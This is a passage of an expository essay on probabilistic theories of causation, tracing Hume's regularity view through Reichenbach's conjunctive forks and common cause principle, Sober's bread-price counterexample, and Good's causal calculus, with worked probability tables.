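# Probabilistic causality in Reichenbach, Good, Suppes, Salmon and Dowe

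## What does it mean to say that a cause is not sufficient for its effect?

Probabilistic theories of causality define causation in terms of probability, on the idea that a cause makes its effect more likely but need not guarantee it. Hans Reichenbach, I. J. Good and Patrick Suppes published the first systematic versions between 1956 and 1970. Wesley Salmon gathered counterexamples to all three and instead explained causation through physical processes, such as the flight of a ball or a beam of light. Phil Dowe then revised Salmon's proposal to use quantities whose total stays constant under the laws of physics, such as energy. The debate concerns whether something can cause an event without being sufficient for it, and whether raising the event's probability is what makes it a cause.

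A cause is sufficient for its effect if, in the circumstances, it leaves no chance that the effect fails to occur.

### Hume's definition

The view that these authors set out to replace goes back to David Hume. In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume looked for whatever binds a cause to its effect and found nothing that anyone could observe. When one billiard ball strikes another and the second moves, an observer sees the two events but no tie between them. The only difference he could find between one collision and many was that after many, people expect the second event when they see the first. He therefore defined a cause as an object followed by another, where every object similar to the first is followed by an object similar to the second. Philosophers call accounts of this type regularity theories.

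Most things people call causes don't meet the definition. Smoking causes lung cancer, but many smokers never develop it. Salmon's *Probabilistic Causality* (1980) gives other everyday examples. A patch of ice causes a car to skid, although many cars cross the same patch without skidding, and low doses of radiation cause leukaemia, although only a small percentage of the people exposed develop it.

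Hume's definition also lets in things that are not causes. Salt that a sorcerer has hexed always dissolves in water, so the hex fits the definition, but unhexed salt dissolves just as reliably. Hume may have thought he had excluded such cases, because he restated his definition as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". But the restatement requires the effect to depend on the cause, whereas his first wording requires the cause to be enough for the effect. The hex does not meet the restated definition, because the salt would have dissolved without it.

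### Missing factors and open outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives two reasons why an effect may not always follow its cause. The description of the cause may leave out other relevant factors, or the outcome may be undetermined even when all of them are included.

In the familiar case, a cause is not sufficient because its description leaves out other relevant factors. Some smokers have a genetic susceptibility to lung cancer and others do not, and some non-smokers have breathed asbestos, so it is no surprise that some smokers never get the disease and some non-smokers do. In *Of Probability*, another section of the *Enquiry*, Hume noted that rhubarb does not always purge and opium does not put everyone to sleep, and that philosophers attribute this to "secret causes" in the structure of the parts. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*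 gives a similar example in the section *Of the Probability of Causes*, where a peasant whose clock has stopped can only remark that clocks often go wrong, but a craftsman opens the case and finds the grain of dust that stopped it.

On this view, smoking, susceptibility and a number of other factors together guarantee cancer. Smoking alone does not guarantee it, and neither do the other factors without smoking. Other combinations, perhaps including asbestos, produce cancer in people who never smoked. J. L. Mackie, who refined Hume's theory of causation, called a factor like smoking an inus condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

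If Mackie's picture fits every case, a cause is insufficient for its effect only when we describe it without the circumstances in which it occurs. Suppose a woman's circumstances guaranteed that she would develop lung cancer if she smoked. Smoking was sufficient for cancer in those circumstances, and only the generalization "smokers develop lung cancer" has exceptions.

A cause would be insufficient in a different sense if the outcome were open. Imagine two smokers alike in every respect, down to the last molecule of their bodies and surroundings, only one of whom develops cancer. Nothing that happened beforehand was sufficient for the cancer, however fully someone describes it. Hume ruled this out, writing that there is "no such thing as Chance in the world". He argued in the *Treatise* that close inspection always turns up a hidden obstacle, such as a grain of dust that stops a clock. This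 generalises from the clocks and similar cases that people have managed to open, so it gives a good reason to look for a hidden obstacle but does not show that there always is one. Salmon called the belief that a full account of every such case would reveal invariable connections "a declaration of faith".

That belief is called determinism. Defining it as the thesis that every event has a sufficient cause is problematic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* illustrates with a man called Ted. The start of a football game on television may be enough to send Ted to the fridge for a beer, but not if an asteroid is about to hit his house or his phone is about to ring with tragic news, and the list of possible disruptions is endless. Philosophers of science therefore prefer to define determinism as the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together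 with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. The state has to be complete because distant things can affect later events. For example, a woman may stay outdoors because a bright star catches her eye, and the starlight she sees was still outside the solar system a month earlier.

Determinism is also distinct from predictability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace conflated the two when he imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position at one instant and so found nothing uncertain. Chaotic systems can obey deterministic laws and still be impossible to forecast, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. So a doctor's inability to predict which smokers will fall ill is no evidence that the outcome is undetermined.

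Physics gave little reason to take open outcomes seriously until quantum mechanics emerged in the 1920s. In June 1926 the physicist Max Born, in *On the quantum mechanics of collision processes*, applied the new theory to an electron that strikes an atom. He treated the incoming electron as a wave and calculated the wave that scatters off the atom. The result gave him a probability for each direction in which the electron might leave and each amount of energy it might exchange with the atom, but not the direction that a particular electron would take. Born then asked whether the outcome was open or whether physicists should hope to discover a missing factor that settles each collision, some further property of the atom such as a phase of its internal motions. He could not exclude such a property, but wrote, "I myself tend to abandon determinism in the atomic world."

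Born's question still has no agreed answer. As quantum mechanics is usually presented, even the fullest possible description of a radium atom gives only a probability that it will decay within a given time. But the equation that governs the quantum state between measurements is deterministic, and many physicists and philosophers hold that the state always follows it. In 1952 David Bohm published a deterministic theory that matches the predictions of standard non-relativistic quantum mechanics. In this theory every particle always has a definite position, and the particles' exact starting positions are the missing factor.

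Indeterminism matters to a theory of causation even if it is only a live possibility. If nothing determines that an event will occur, then no earlier event was sufficient for it, and anyone who keeps Hume's definition must conclude that it had no cause. Philosophers still dispute whether to accept that conclusion. Those who reject it need a definition of "cause" that does not presuppose determinism, and the obvious approach is to define it in terms of probability.

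### Raising a probability

The conditional probability of E given C, written P(E|C), is the probability that E and C both occur divided by the probability that C occurs:

P(E|C) = P(E and C) / P(C)

In a population, this means finding what share of the people with C also have E. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 people.

| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Total | Probability of lung cancer |
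|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20 | 180 | 200 | 20/200 = 0.10 |
| Non-smokers | 8 | 792 | 800 | 8/800 = 0.01 |
| Everyone | 28 | 972 | 1,000 | 28/1,000 = 0.028 |

C raises the probability of E when P(E|C) is greater than P(E|not-C). Here 0.10 is greater than 0.01, so smoking raises the probability of lung cancer. Some authors instead compare P(E|C) with the overall probability P(E), which is 0.028 here. The two tests always agree, because P(E) is an average of P(E|C) and P(E|not-C), weighted by the sizes of the two groups. P(E|C) is therefore greater than P(E) exactly when it is greater than P(E|not-C).

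On the simplest probabilistic theory, then, C causes E just in case C raises the probability of E. This is consistent with the 180 healthy smokers and the eight non-smokers with cancer. The theory also correctly implies that hexing the salt does not cause it to dissolve, since the salt dissolves with probability 1 whether or not anyone has hexed it. Hume's exceptionless causes are the extreme case in which P(E|C) equals 1.

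As it stands, though, the simple theory fails in two ways. One is that probability-raising runs in both directions. Starting from the inequality P(E|C) > P(E), multiply both sides by P(C), and then divide both sides by P(E):

P(E and C) > P(E) × P(C)

P(C|E) > P(C)

Whenever C raises the probability of E, E also raises the probability of C. In the table, 20 of the 28 people with lung cancer smoke (about 71 per cent), against 180 of the 972 without it (about 19 per cent). Lung cancer therefore raises the probability of smoking, but it does not cause anyone to smoke. A theory needs something besides probability-raising to determine the direction of causation, and the simplest way is to stipulate that causes come before their effects.

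The other failure concerns two effects of one cause. Suppose that half of the 200 smokers have tobacco stains on their fingers, that no non-smoker does, and that the stains have no influence on health. Ten of the 100 people with stains develop lung cancer, the usual rate for smokers. Among the 900 people without stains there are 18 cases, a rate of 0.02. Stained fingers therefore raise the probability of lung cancer fivefold without causing any cases, because everyone with stains smokes and smokers are more likely to develop the disease. Requiring a cause to precede its effect does not help, since the stains may appear years before the cancer, just as a barometer falls before a storm that it does not cause. It does help to look at smokers alone. Their rate is 10 in 100 with or without stains, so once it is given that a person smokes, the stains make no further difference to the probability.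 Reichenbach called this screening off, and both he and Suppes built their definitions of a cause on it.

### Kinds of event and single events

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about general causation, a relation between kinds of event, and it mentions no particular person or time. "Jill's heavy smoking during the 2000s caused her to develop lung cancer" is a claim about singular causation, also called actual or token causation, which is a relation between two particular events. It implies that Jill smoked heavily and developed lung cancer. The general claim implies nothing about Jill, and it could be true of a population in which no smoker had yet developed lung cancer.

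Probability-raising fits general claims more easily than claims about single events. The table supports the statement that smoking causes lung cancer, provided that nothing else accounts for the difference between 0.10 and 0.01, in the way that smoking accounts for the higher cancer rate among people with stained fingers. It gives much weaker support to the claim that smoking caused a particular patient's cancer. If the smokers resembled the non-smokers in every other way, about two of the 200 would have developed cancer without smoking, and the table doesn't show which two. So although all 20 patients raised their probability of the disease by smoking, smoking may not have caused it in each of them. This is why several of the best-known counterexamples to the probabilistic theories are about single events.

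### The five authors

As early as 1925, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach*, Reichenbach (1891–1953) treated probability as more fundamental than causality and accepted that increasingly precise measurement might never lead to deterministic laws. His main work on the subject, *The Direction of Time*, was published posthumously in 1956. He wanted to derive the direction of time from causal relations, so he could not stipulate that causes come before their effects.

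Good (1916–2009) was an English mathematician and statistician who worked on the German Enigma code with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park (Virginia Tech, *In Memoriam*, 2009). In "A Causal Calculus" (1961–62), he wanted to quantify how strongly one event tends to cause another. Suppes (1922–2014), of Stanford University, wanted definitions that scientists could use in their probabilistic models, including those in the psychology of learning. He had worked out most of *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1970) in lectures before he discovered Good's articles, and the book does not mention Reichenbach's 1956 theory.

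Salmon (1925–2001) wrote his doctorate under Reichenbach in Los Angeles. He wanted a theory of scientific explanation in which explaining a phenomenon means, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, "to exhibit the causal mechanisms" behind it. His 1980 article was the first sustained comparison of Reichenbach, Good and Suppes, and he judged all three theories "seriously flawed". Dowe, who later co-edited a volume of Salmon's posthumous essays, criticized the theory Salmon proposed in their place. In *Physical Causation* (2000), Dowe wanted to establish what causation is in the actual physical world, whatever people may mean by the word.

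## How did Reichenbach define causal relations by probabilities?

Reichenbach approached causation by asking what distinguishes the past from the future. Nothing in a deterministic theory does, if Laplace's intelligence could work out the whole past as easily as the whole future from the present state of the world. In *The causal structure of the world* (1925, in English 1978), Reichenbach therefore proposed to describe nature without "the hypothesis of strict causality". He claimed that such a description could do everything physics does and also account for the difference between past and future.

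Reichenbach's first attempt relied on whether a probability relation exists between two events. Salmon's *The Causal Structure of the World* (2010), a lecture published after his death, gives the example of a player who needs a double six to pay for his mother's operation. The operation depends on both dice, but this shared effect creates no probability relation between them. If two people fall ill the same night after sharing wild mushrooms, however, the meal does create a relation between their illnesses. Reichenbach concluded that common causes produce probability relations between simultaneous events and common effects do not. But in 1925 he decided whether a relation existed by asking whether a causal chain connected the events, so he could hardly use the relation to define causation.

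*The Direction of Time* uses the sizes of probabilities, which Reichenbach understood as long-run frequencies of kinds of event. He planned to define "earlier" and "later" in terms of cause and effect, and cause and effect in terms of probabilities.

Reichenbach used a relation he called causal betweenness to put events in order, and a pattern he called the conjunctive fork to give that order a direction. He treated the two separately because events can have an order without having a direction. For example, if a film of a ball rolling without friction from A through B to C is played backwards, it shows the ball rolling from C through B to A, which the laws of mechanics also allow. A viewer couldn't tell from the film which way time ran, but B is between A and C either way.

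### Causal betweenness

An event B is causally between A and C if three conditions hold:

1 > P(C|B) > P(C|A) > P(C) > 0

1 > P(A|B) > P(A|C) > P(A) > 0

P(C|A and B) = P(C|B)

Let A be having a housemate with flu, B catching flu, and C running a high fever. The invented figures below describe 1,000 people.

| | High fever | No high fever | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill housemate, caught flu | 40 | 60 | 100 |
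| Ill housemate, escaped flu | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| No ill housemate, caught flu | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| No ill housemate, escaped flu | 38 | 722 | 760 |
| Everyone | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

The top line of the definition compares probabilities of fever, which rise from 0.099 for everyone to 0.225 for people with an ill housemate and 0.40 for people who caught flu. The middle line compares probabilities of having an ill housemate, which rise from 0.20 for everyone to 0.45 for people with a fever and 0.71 for people with flu.

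The equation in the bottom line states that B screens off A from C, as smoking screens off stained fingers from lung cancer. Among people with flu the fever rate is 0.40 whether or not they have an ill housemate (40 in 100, and 16 in 40). The condition has an equivalent form, which Reichenbach used for forks:

P(A and C|B) = P(A|B) × P(C|B)

The two forms agree because P(A and C|B) always equals P(A|B) × P(C|A and B), and when B screens off A from C, the last term equals P(C|B).

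The requirement that the probabilities stay below 1 also prevents the screening-off equation from holding automatically. If everyone who caught flu had an ill housemate, P(A|B) would be 1. Adding A to B would then pick out the same people, so the equation would hold however flu spreads.

Reichenbach proved that at most one of three events can lie causally between the other two. Chvátal and Wu (2009) give a simple argument for this in *On Reichenbach's causal betweenness*. For any two events, divide the probability that both occur by the product of their separate probabilities. A ratio above 1 means that they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. In the flu example, the ratio is about 3.6 for the ill housemate and flu, 4.0 for flu and fever, and 2.3 for the ill housemate and fever. The event in the middle, here flu, is the one missing from the pair with the lowest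 ratio, and only one event can be missing from that pair.

Exchanging A and C leaves the definition unchanged, so it places flu between the ill housemate and the fever without determining which of those came first.

The inequalities are more doubtful than the equation. Reichenbach thought that statistical influence weakens with causal distance, but Glymour's *As Time Goes By* points out that a remote cause can act by two routes at once. The effect may then be more probable given the remote cause than given either intermediate event alone. Salmon objected that intermediate events sometimes lower the probability of what follows, as when a golf ball hits a branch and drops into the hole.

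### The conjunctive fork

Reichenbach turned to coincidences to find a direction. If both lamps in a room go out at once, people look for a blown fuse rather than suppose that both bulbs failed by chance. If several actors in a play fall ill on the same evening, people suspect a meal they shared.

Let A and B be the two coinciding events and C the suspected cause. The three form a conjunctive fork when these four conditions hold:

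P(A and B|C) = P(A|C) × P(B|C)

P(A and B|not-C) = P(A|not-C) × P(B|not-C)

P(A|C) > P(A|not-C)

P(B|C) > P(B|not-C)

According to the two equations, A and B are independent of each other both when C is present and when it is absent. The two inequalities mean that C raises the probability of A and of B.

Together the conditions entail that A and B are correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than independent events would. To see this, write c for P(C), a and a′ for the probability of A with and without C, and b and b′ for the probability of B with and without C. Averaging over the cases with and without C gives

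P(A) = ca + (1 − c)a′

P(B) = cb + (1 − c)b′

P(A and B) = cab + (1 − c)a′b′

The last line uses the two equations of the fork, which allow multiplication within each case. Multiplying P(A) by P(B) gives

P(A)P(B) = c²ab + c(1 − c)(ab′ + a′b) + (1 − c)²a′b′

Subtracting this from P(A and B) leaves c(1 − c)(ab − ab′ − a′b + a′b′), and the bracket factorises into (a − a′)(b − b′). In the original notation,

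P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) = P(C)(1 − P(C)) × (P(A|C) − P(A|not-C)) × (P(B|C) − P(B|not-C))

Every factor on the right is positive if C sometimes occurs and sometimes does not. The correlation between A and B therefore follows from C's separate influence on each.

Suppose that two actors dine together every night and that the food is spoiled one night in ten. Each falls ill with probability 0.6 if the food is spoiled and 0.05 if it is not. Each actor's overall probability of illness is then

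0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105

If the illnesses were independent, both would be ill with probability 0.105², which is 0.011025. The actual probability is

0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.036 + 0.00225 = 0.03825

The difference is 0.027225, which matches the formula's 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.55 × 0.55. Over 1,000 nights, both actors would be ill on about 38, compared with about 11 if their illnesses were unrelated. The spoiled food is not a sufficient cause of either illness, since an actor who eats it stays well four times in ten.

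Spoiled food is also causally between the two illnesses. The probability that one actor is ill is 0.105 on any night, about 0.36 if the other is ill and 0.6 if the food is spoiled, and spoiled food screens off each illness from the other. The dinner came before both illnesses, so "causally between" does not mean "between in time". An event that is causally between two others need not form a conjunctive fork with them, because betweenness requires screening off only when the middle event is present, whereas a fork also requires it when that event is absent. *Patterns of conjunctive forks* (2016) gives a case of betweenness without a fork. The flu example would become another if an ill housemate made fever likelier among people who did not catch the flu.

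If C is always present, the factor P(C)(1 − P(C)) is zero, so C cannot produce a correlation through a fork. Salmon once presented the physicist Jean Perrin's case for the existence of atoms as an argument to a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* rejects that reading because atoms are never absent.

Reichenbach's theory allows a common cause to be insufficient for its effects, but only where one effect sometimes occurs without the other. Reichenbach also imagined two neighbouring geysers that spout irregularly but always together. Let C be an event that forms a conjunctive fork with the two eruptions, and suppose that C left some chance that the first geyser would stay quiet. Given C, the eruptions are independent, so the second geyser would sometimes spout without the first, which by hypothesis never happens. C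 must therefore guarantee both eruptions, and similar reasoning shows that neither can occur without C. In *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, Hofer-Szabó sets out the general proof, which he credits to Bas van Fraassen, that the correlation in a fork is perfect exactly when the common cause is deterministic. Van Fraassen objected that Reichenbach's approach therefore requires hidden deterministic factors wherever a correlation is perfect, which matters most for quantum measurements.

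### The common cause principle

In its shortest form, Reichenbach's principle of the common cause reads, "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." The longer form is that if A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and neither causes the other, then some common cause C forms a conjunctive fork with them.

San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, distinguishes the claim that a common cause exists from the claim that it satisfies the four fork conditions. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. For instance, if two actors share their dinners and a draughty dressing room, either of which can make them ill, they may still tend to fall ill together on nights when the food is spoiled, because the draught affects both. Spoiled food is then a common cause that does not screen off the illnesses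 by itself. Reichenbach answered such cases by letting C stand for the occurrence of any one of several causes, and he thought that a more detailed description of the cause would usually restore independence. The more detailed description matters more here, because the actors' illnesses become independent only when it specifies both whether the food was spoiled and whether the room was cold.

Reichenbach's common cause principle also applies well to the history of languages. English words that begin with F often have Spanish counterparts that begin with P, as in "foot" and "pie", "fish" and "pez", "father" and "padre". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains the pattern by a consonant in Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of both languages, which became F in the Germanic languages and P in the Romance ones. The correlation between the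 sounds is evidence of common descent even if the sounds don't resemble each other. For example, linguists also count the correspondence between "du" in Latin words and "erk" in Armenian ones as evidence.

The principle supports conclusions about kinds of event better than about particular events. In the dinner example, if both actors are ill, the probability that the food was spoiled is 0.036/0.03825, or about 0.94. On the other 6 per cent of such nights, the food was fine and both fell ill for unrelated reasons. Reichenbach accepted that a single coincidence makes a common cause only probable, and that the probability rises the more often the coincidence recurs.

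### From forks to the direction of time

The four conditions do not mention time, and Reichenbach thought that a common effect, such as a large cloud that might form when steam from his two geysers merges, could satisfy them just as a common cause could. He called a fork closed if both an earlier and a later event satisfy the conditions, open to the future if only an earlier event does, and open to the past if only a later one does.

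Reichenbach claimed that the world contains a great many forks open to the future and few or none open to the past. He used this asymmetry to define the direction of time. In a fork open on one side, the event that screens off the other two is the earlier one. On his account, common causes therefore come first by definition, rather than as an empirical discovery.

Reichenbach based his argument for the asymmetry on the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of a closed system can grow but not shrink. A footprint on a smooth beach is an ordered state, and anyone who sees it infers that something recently acted on the sand. Reichenbach reasoned the same way about correlations. If P(A) and P(B) are fixed, the entropy of the four possible combinations of A and B is greatest when the two are independent, so a correlation is a kind of order, from which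 he inferred an earlier interaction. If a fork had only a common effect, a later event would have to explain the correlation, and he regarded such a "final cause" as incompatible with the second law.

The analogy is weaker than it looks because, as Paul Horwich objected, people also infer past interactions from disorder. A city in rubble has higher entropy than one with its buildings standing, yet the rubble suggests a bombing.

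Frank Arntzenius raised a more damaging problem within the classical physics that Reichenbach used. If the food is spoiled tonight, the world is in one of a certain set of microscopic states, which deterministic laws carry forward to a definite set of states next week. The world will be in one of those later states exactly when the food was spoiled tonight, so that later event has the same probability relations to the two illnesses as the spoiled food does. It therefore also satisfies the fork conditions and closes the fork. The same construction works for every fork. One could reply that next week's states share nothing except their history and so are not a real event, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that statistical mechanics gives no principled reason to expect the earlier set to be the coherent one every time.

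Glymour objects that common effects do not usually satisfy the fork conditions, because independent causes generally become dependent once their effect is given. Present-day methods use this fact to find the direction of causation. Reichenbach still has defenders among physicists, including Rovelli (2022), who argues in *Back to Reichenbach* that Reichenbach's account, with recent work on cosmology, records and agency added, is the best available account of the physical basis of cause and of time's direction.

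Reichenbach used the time order to define what he called causal relevance. An event A is causally relevant to a later event E if P(E|A) > P(E) and no set of events earlier than A, or simultaneous with it, screens off A from E. Stained fingers are not causally relevant to lung cancer, because the smoking that began before the stains screens them off. Without the restriction to earlier and simultaneous events, the housemate's illness would not count as a cause of the fever, because catching flu, which happens after the housemate falls ill, screens it off. Reichenbach also tried to prove that his probabilistic definitions agree with the test of whether a process can carry a mark, but *Probability and Causality* (1982) found that the proof fails.

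### A bus ride that causes nothing

Ellis Crasnow devised an example that meets Reichenbach's conditions for a fork even though C causes neither A nor B. Brown usually takes the 8.30 bus to his office and makes coffee when he arrives. On some mornings he takes the 7.30 bus instead, finds that his secretary has already made coffee, and someone arrives to meet him. Let A be the secretary's coffee, B the visitor's arrival and C the early bus. A and B tend to occur together, C raises the probability of each, and given which bus Brown takes, neither A nor B changes the probability of the other. The common cause is an appointment that the secretary made by telephone the day before.

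Brown takes the bus exactly when there is an appointment, so any probability given the bus equals the probability given the appointment, and the bus can replace the appointment. Similar cases are easy to construct. Salmon imagines a dormitory where the staff realise, before anyone is ill, that dinner was spoiled, and send for a stomach pump. The pump's arrival forms a fork with the illnesses of any two students.

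If A and B are correlated, even A itself can take the place of C and trivially satisfy the conditions. Given A, the probability of A is 1, so the joint probability of A and B equals the product of their separate probabilities. Given not-A, both the joint probability and the product are zero. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues note in *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* that the definition allows such cases and does not distinguish a common cause from a direct causal link between A and B.

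One reply is that Reichenbach's principle implies only that certain correlations have a common cause that satisfies the four conditions. It does not follow that whatever satisfies them is a common cause. His definition of causal relevance also handles Brown's case correctly, since the bus ride does not count as causally relevant to the coffee when the earlier telephone call screens it off.

But that verdict relies on knowing that the call came first, and Reichenbach wanted to define time order by forks. Suppose that Brown also goes home early on exactly the days when he has an appointment. His departure then forms a fork with the coffee and the visitor too, so the fork is closed by a later event as well as an earlier one. The same happens whenever a common cause leaves a reliable trace, so the open forks that Reichenbach needed may be much rarer than he thought.

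In reply, Salmon himself gives up defining causal relations by probabilities alone. In his last lecture, he distinguishes the telephone call from the bus ride physically, because suitable causal processes run from the call to the secretary's coffee and to the visitor, but none run from the bus.

### Bread prices and sea levels

Crasnow's example leaves the common cause principle standing, because Brown's coincidence does have a common cause. Elliott Sober attacked the principle itself with a correlation that has none. In *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), he argued that any two quantities that rise steadily over time will be correlated even if they are causally independent. His data cover eight years:

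| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Price of bread in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

In Sober's example, the average Venetian sea level is 26.5 and the average British bread price is 11.625. Each is above its average in four of the eight years. If they were independent, both would be above average in a quarter of the years, but both are above average in half of them. Nobody supposes that Venetian sea levels affect British bread prices, or that anything worth calling a common cause drives both. Sober's explanation was that the two rise from separate causes.

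Kevin Hoover replied that the table shows an association in a sample, not a correlation between probabilities. We can estimate the proportion of black balls in an urn by drawing from it because each draw is independent of the last and the contents of the urn stay the same. But a high sea level this year makes a high level next year likely, and the typical level is itself changing, so the frequency over eight years does not estimate any stable probability. Whether there is a correlation also depends on how the events are defined. If A is that the bread price rose during the year and B is that the sea level rose, both happen every year, so P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) = 1 and the events are uncorrelated.

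This defence may exclude too much. The record of the theatre company's illnesses is also a time series, because an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, and an infection can leave him immune later on. If dependence from one day to the next disqualifies a correlation, it also disqualifies some of the cases that made the principle attractive.

Daniel Steel accepted that the bread and the tides are correlated and explained the correlation by mixing. Two quantities can be independent within each of two populations but dependent in the combined population. Here the populations are two periods. In the first four years neither quantity is ever above its average, in the last four both always are, and the correlation appears only when the periods are combined. Sober had also considered this explanation. He thought it was correct and counted it against Reichenbach, since mixing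 produces a correlation without a common cause. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, found problems both with attempts to explain the example away and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences, and proposed a revised version of the principle.

On the mixing explanation, even a date can satisfy all four fork conditions. Let C be the event that the year is one of the last four. Sea level and the price of bread are both above average with probability 1 given C and probability 0 given not-C, so C meets the conditions, although a date does not raise the sea or the price of bread. San Pedro discusses Sober's example alongside a theorem of Hofer-Szabó and colleagues, which shows that for any finite set of correlations in a classical probability model, the model can be enlarged to include events that satisfy Reichenbach's conditions.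 The mathematics therefore can neither refute nor support the claim that a common cause exists. Anyone who claims that bread prices and sea levels share a common cause has to name something that acts on both.

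## How did Good measure the strength of a cause?

Reichenbach defined when one event is causally relevant to another, but not how strongly. Good set out to measure that strength in "A Causal Calculus", a two-part paper with 24 axioms and 18 theorems. Salmon suggests in *Causality and Explanation* that philosophers neglected the paper partly because its mathematics is forbidding. Good took the order of time as given and stipulated that causes come before their effects.

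Good defined two quantities. Q(E:F) is the tendency of an event F to cause a later event E, and χ(E:F) (chi) is the degree to which F actually caused E. He later compared the first to attempted murder and the second to murder. An attempt has some tendency to cause death even if the victim survives, but it has caused a death only if the victim dies.

### The tendency to cause

Good defined Q as the strength of the evidence against F that the absence of E would provide. Suppose a walker may have dropped a lit match in a dry field, and the field burns by evening with probability 0.6 if he did and 0.2 if he did not (these figures are invented). If the field has not burned by evening, that is some evidence that he dropped no match.

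To measure it, Good used what he called the weight of evidence, which is the change that a piece of evidence makes to the logarithm of a hypothesis's odds. The odds against F are P(not-F) divided by P(F). By the definition of conditional probability,

P(not-F|not-E) = P(not-F) × P(not-E|not-F) / P(not-E)

P(F|not-E) = P(F) × P(not-E|F) / P(not-E)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one cancels P(not-E). The absence of E therefore multiplies the odds against F by P(not-E|not-F) / P(not-E|F), and Q is the logarithm of that factor:

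Q(E:F) = log [P(not-E|not-F) / P(not-E|F)]

For the match, the factor is 0.8/0.4, so Q is log 2, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. If the odds that the walker dropped no match were even beforehand, an evening without a fire raises them to two to one. Because Q is a logarithm, its values for separate pieces of evidence can be added. According to *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), Good proved that, apart from a choice of scale, this is the only function of the two likelihoods whose values add in this way and which also determines the new probability of a hypothesis from the old one.

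Q is zero if F makes no difference to E and negative if F makes E less likely. It grows without limit as P(E|F) approaches 1, because the bottom of the fraction approaches zero. If the chance of a fire without the match stays at 0.2, the values are:

| Chance of fire with the match | Factor | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 2.08 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 4.38 |
| 0.999 | 800 | 6.68 |
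| 1 | infinite | infinite |

In the bottom row the match is a sufficient cause, so if the field has not burned, nobody dropped a match. A sufficient cause is thus the limiting case of an insufficient one. The formula is undefined for the hexed salt, because salt always dissolves, hexed or not, and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero.

The Q values of independent causes also add together. Suppose a broken bottle that focuses sunlight would, like the match, halve the chance that the field escapes fire. If the two act independently, together they cut that chance to a quarter of what it was, so their combined Q is log 4, the sum of log 2 for each.

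Salmon first objected that Q measures only a correlation. A falling barometer makes a storm more likely, so by this measure it would have a tendency to cause storms. He later withdrew the objection and apologised, because he had overlooked a condition in Good's article. All the probabilities in Q are conditional on the laws of nature and on the complete state of the world just before F. Given the state of the atmosphere at that moment, the barometer's fall makes no difference to the chance of a storm, so Q is zero. When Good restated the theory in 1984, under the name "causal propensity", he kept this condition in the definition.

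Nobody knows the complete state of the world at any moment, so any value someone calculates for Q is an estimate that depends on which factors they have taken into account.

### Watson and the boulder

Good illustrates how Q and χ can differ with an example in which Sherlock Holmes stands at the foot of a cliff, with Dr Watson, Professor Moriarty and a loose boulder directly above him. Watson knows that Moriarty is about to push the boulder onto Holmes. He decides that the best chance of saving Holmes is to push it first, far enough out to miss him. But Watson isn't skillful enough, and the boulder kills Holmes.

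Suppose Holmes had a 0.99 chance of dying if Watson did nothing and a 0.3 chance once Watson decided to push. Then Q is log (0.01/0.7), or about −4.2. Good wrote that the decision "had a tendency to prevent E and yet caused it". He counted the decision as a cause because a chain of events ran from it to the death, and each event in the chain strongly caused the next.

Good generalised this remedy. In his theory, a chain is "cut" if any of its links has no strength. In a later correction, he noted that a cut chain "can often be uncut by filling in more detail". Salmon calls filling in this detail the method of interpolated causal links.

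Adding events is not enough by itself. The philosopher Paul Humphreys proved that when each stage of a chain has only two alternatives and each event depends only on the one before, the signs of the links multiply like the signs of numbers. So if the first event lowers the probability of the last, at least one link must be negative. If the intermediate event is simply "a boulder is falling towards Holmes", Watson's decision makes that event less likely, and the chain stays cut.

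The remedy works if the intermediate event is "the boulder that Watson pushed is falling towards Holmes", because both links are then positive. There are now three possibilities: Watson pushes the boulder and it heads for Holmes, Watson pushes it and it heads wide, or Moriarty pushes it. Watson's decision to push raises the probability of the first from 0 to about 0.3. Once Watson has pushed the boulder, Moriarty no longer can, so Holmes will almost certainly die if it heads for him and live if it does not.

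But on these figures the first link has a Q of only log (1/0.7), or 0.36, because Watson's push was more likely to miss, so it is hard to see why Good called every link strong. Salmon thought that the decision "fully caused" the death. If so, the example shows that a cause can lower the probability of its effect but is little help in measuring degrees of causing. He also doubted that there are always intermediate events, and gave the example of an atom that drops between energy levels with nothing in between.

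### Chains and nets

Good calculated degrees of actual causing by analogy with electrical circuits. A link in a chain has a strength S, which is its Q-value, or zero if Q is negative. It also has a resistance R, and the two are related by

e^(−R) + e^(−S) = 1

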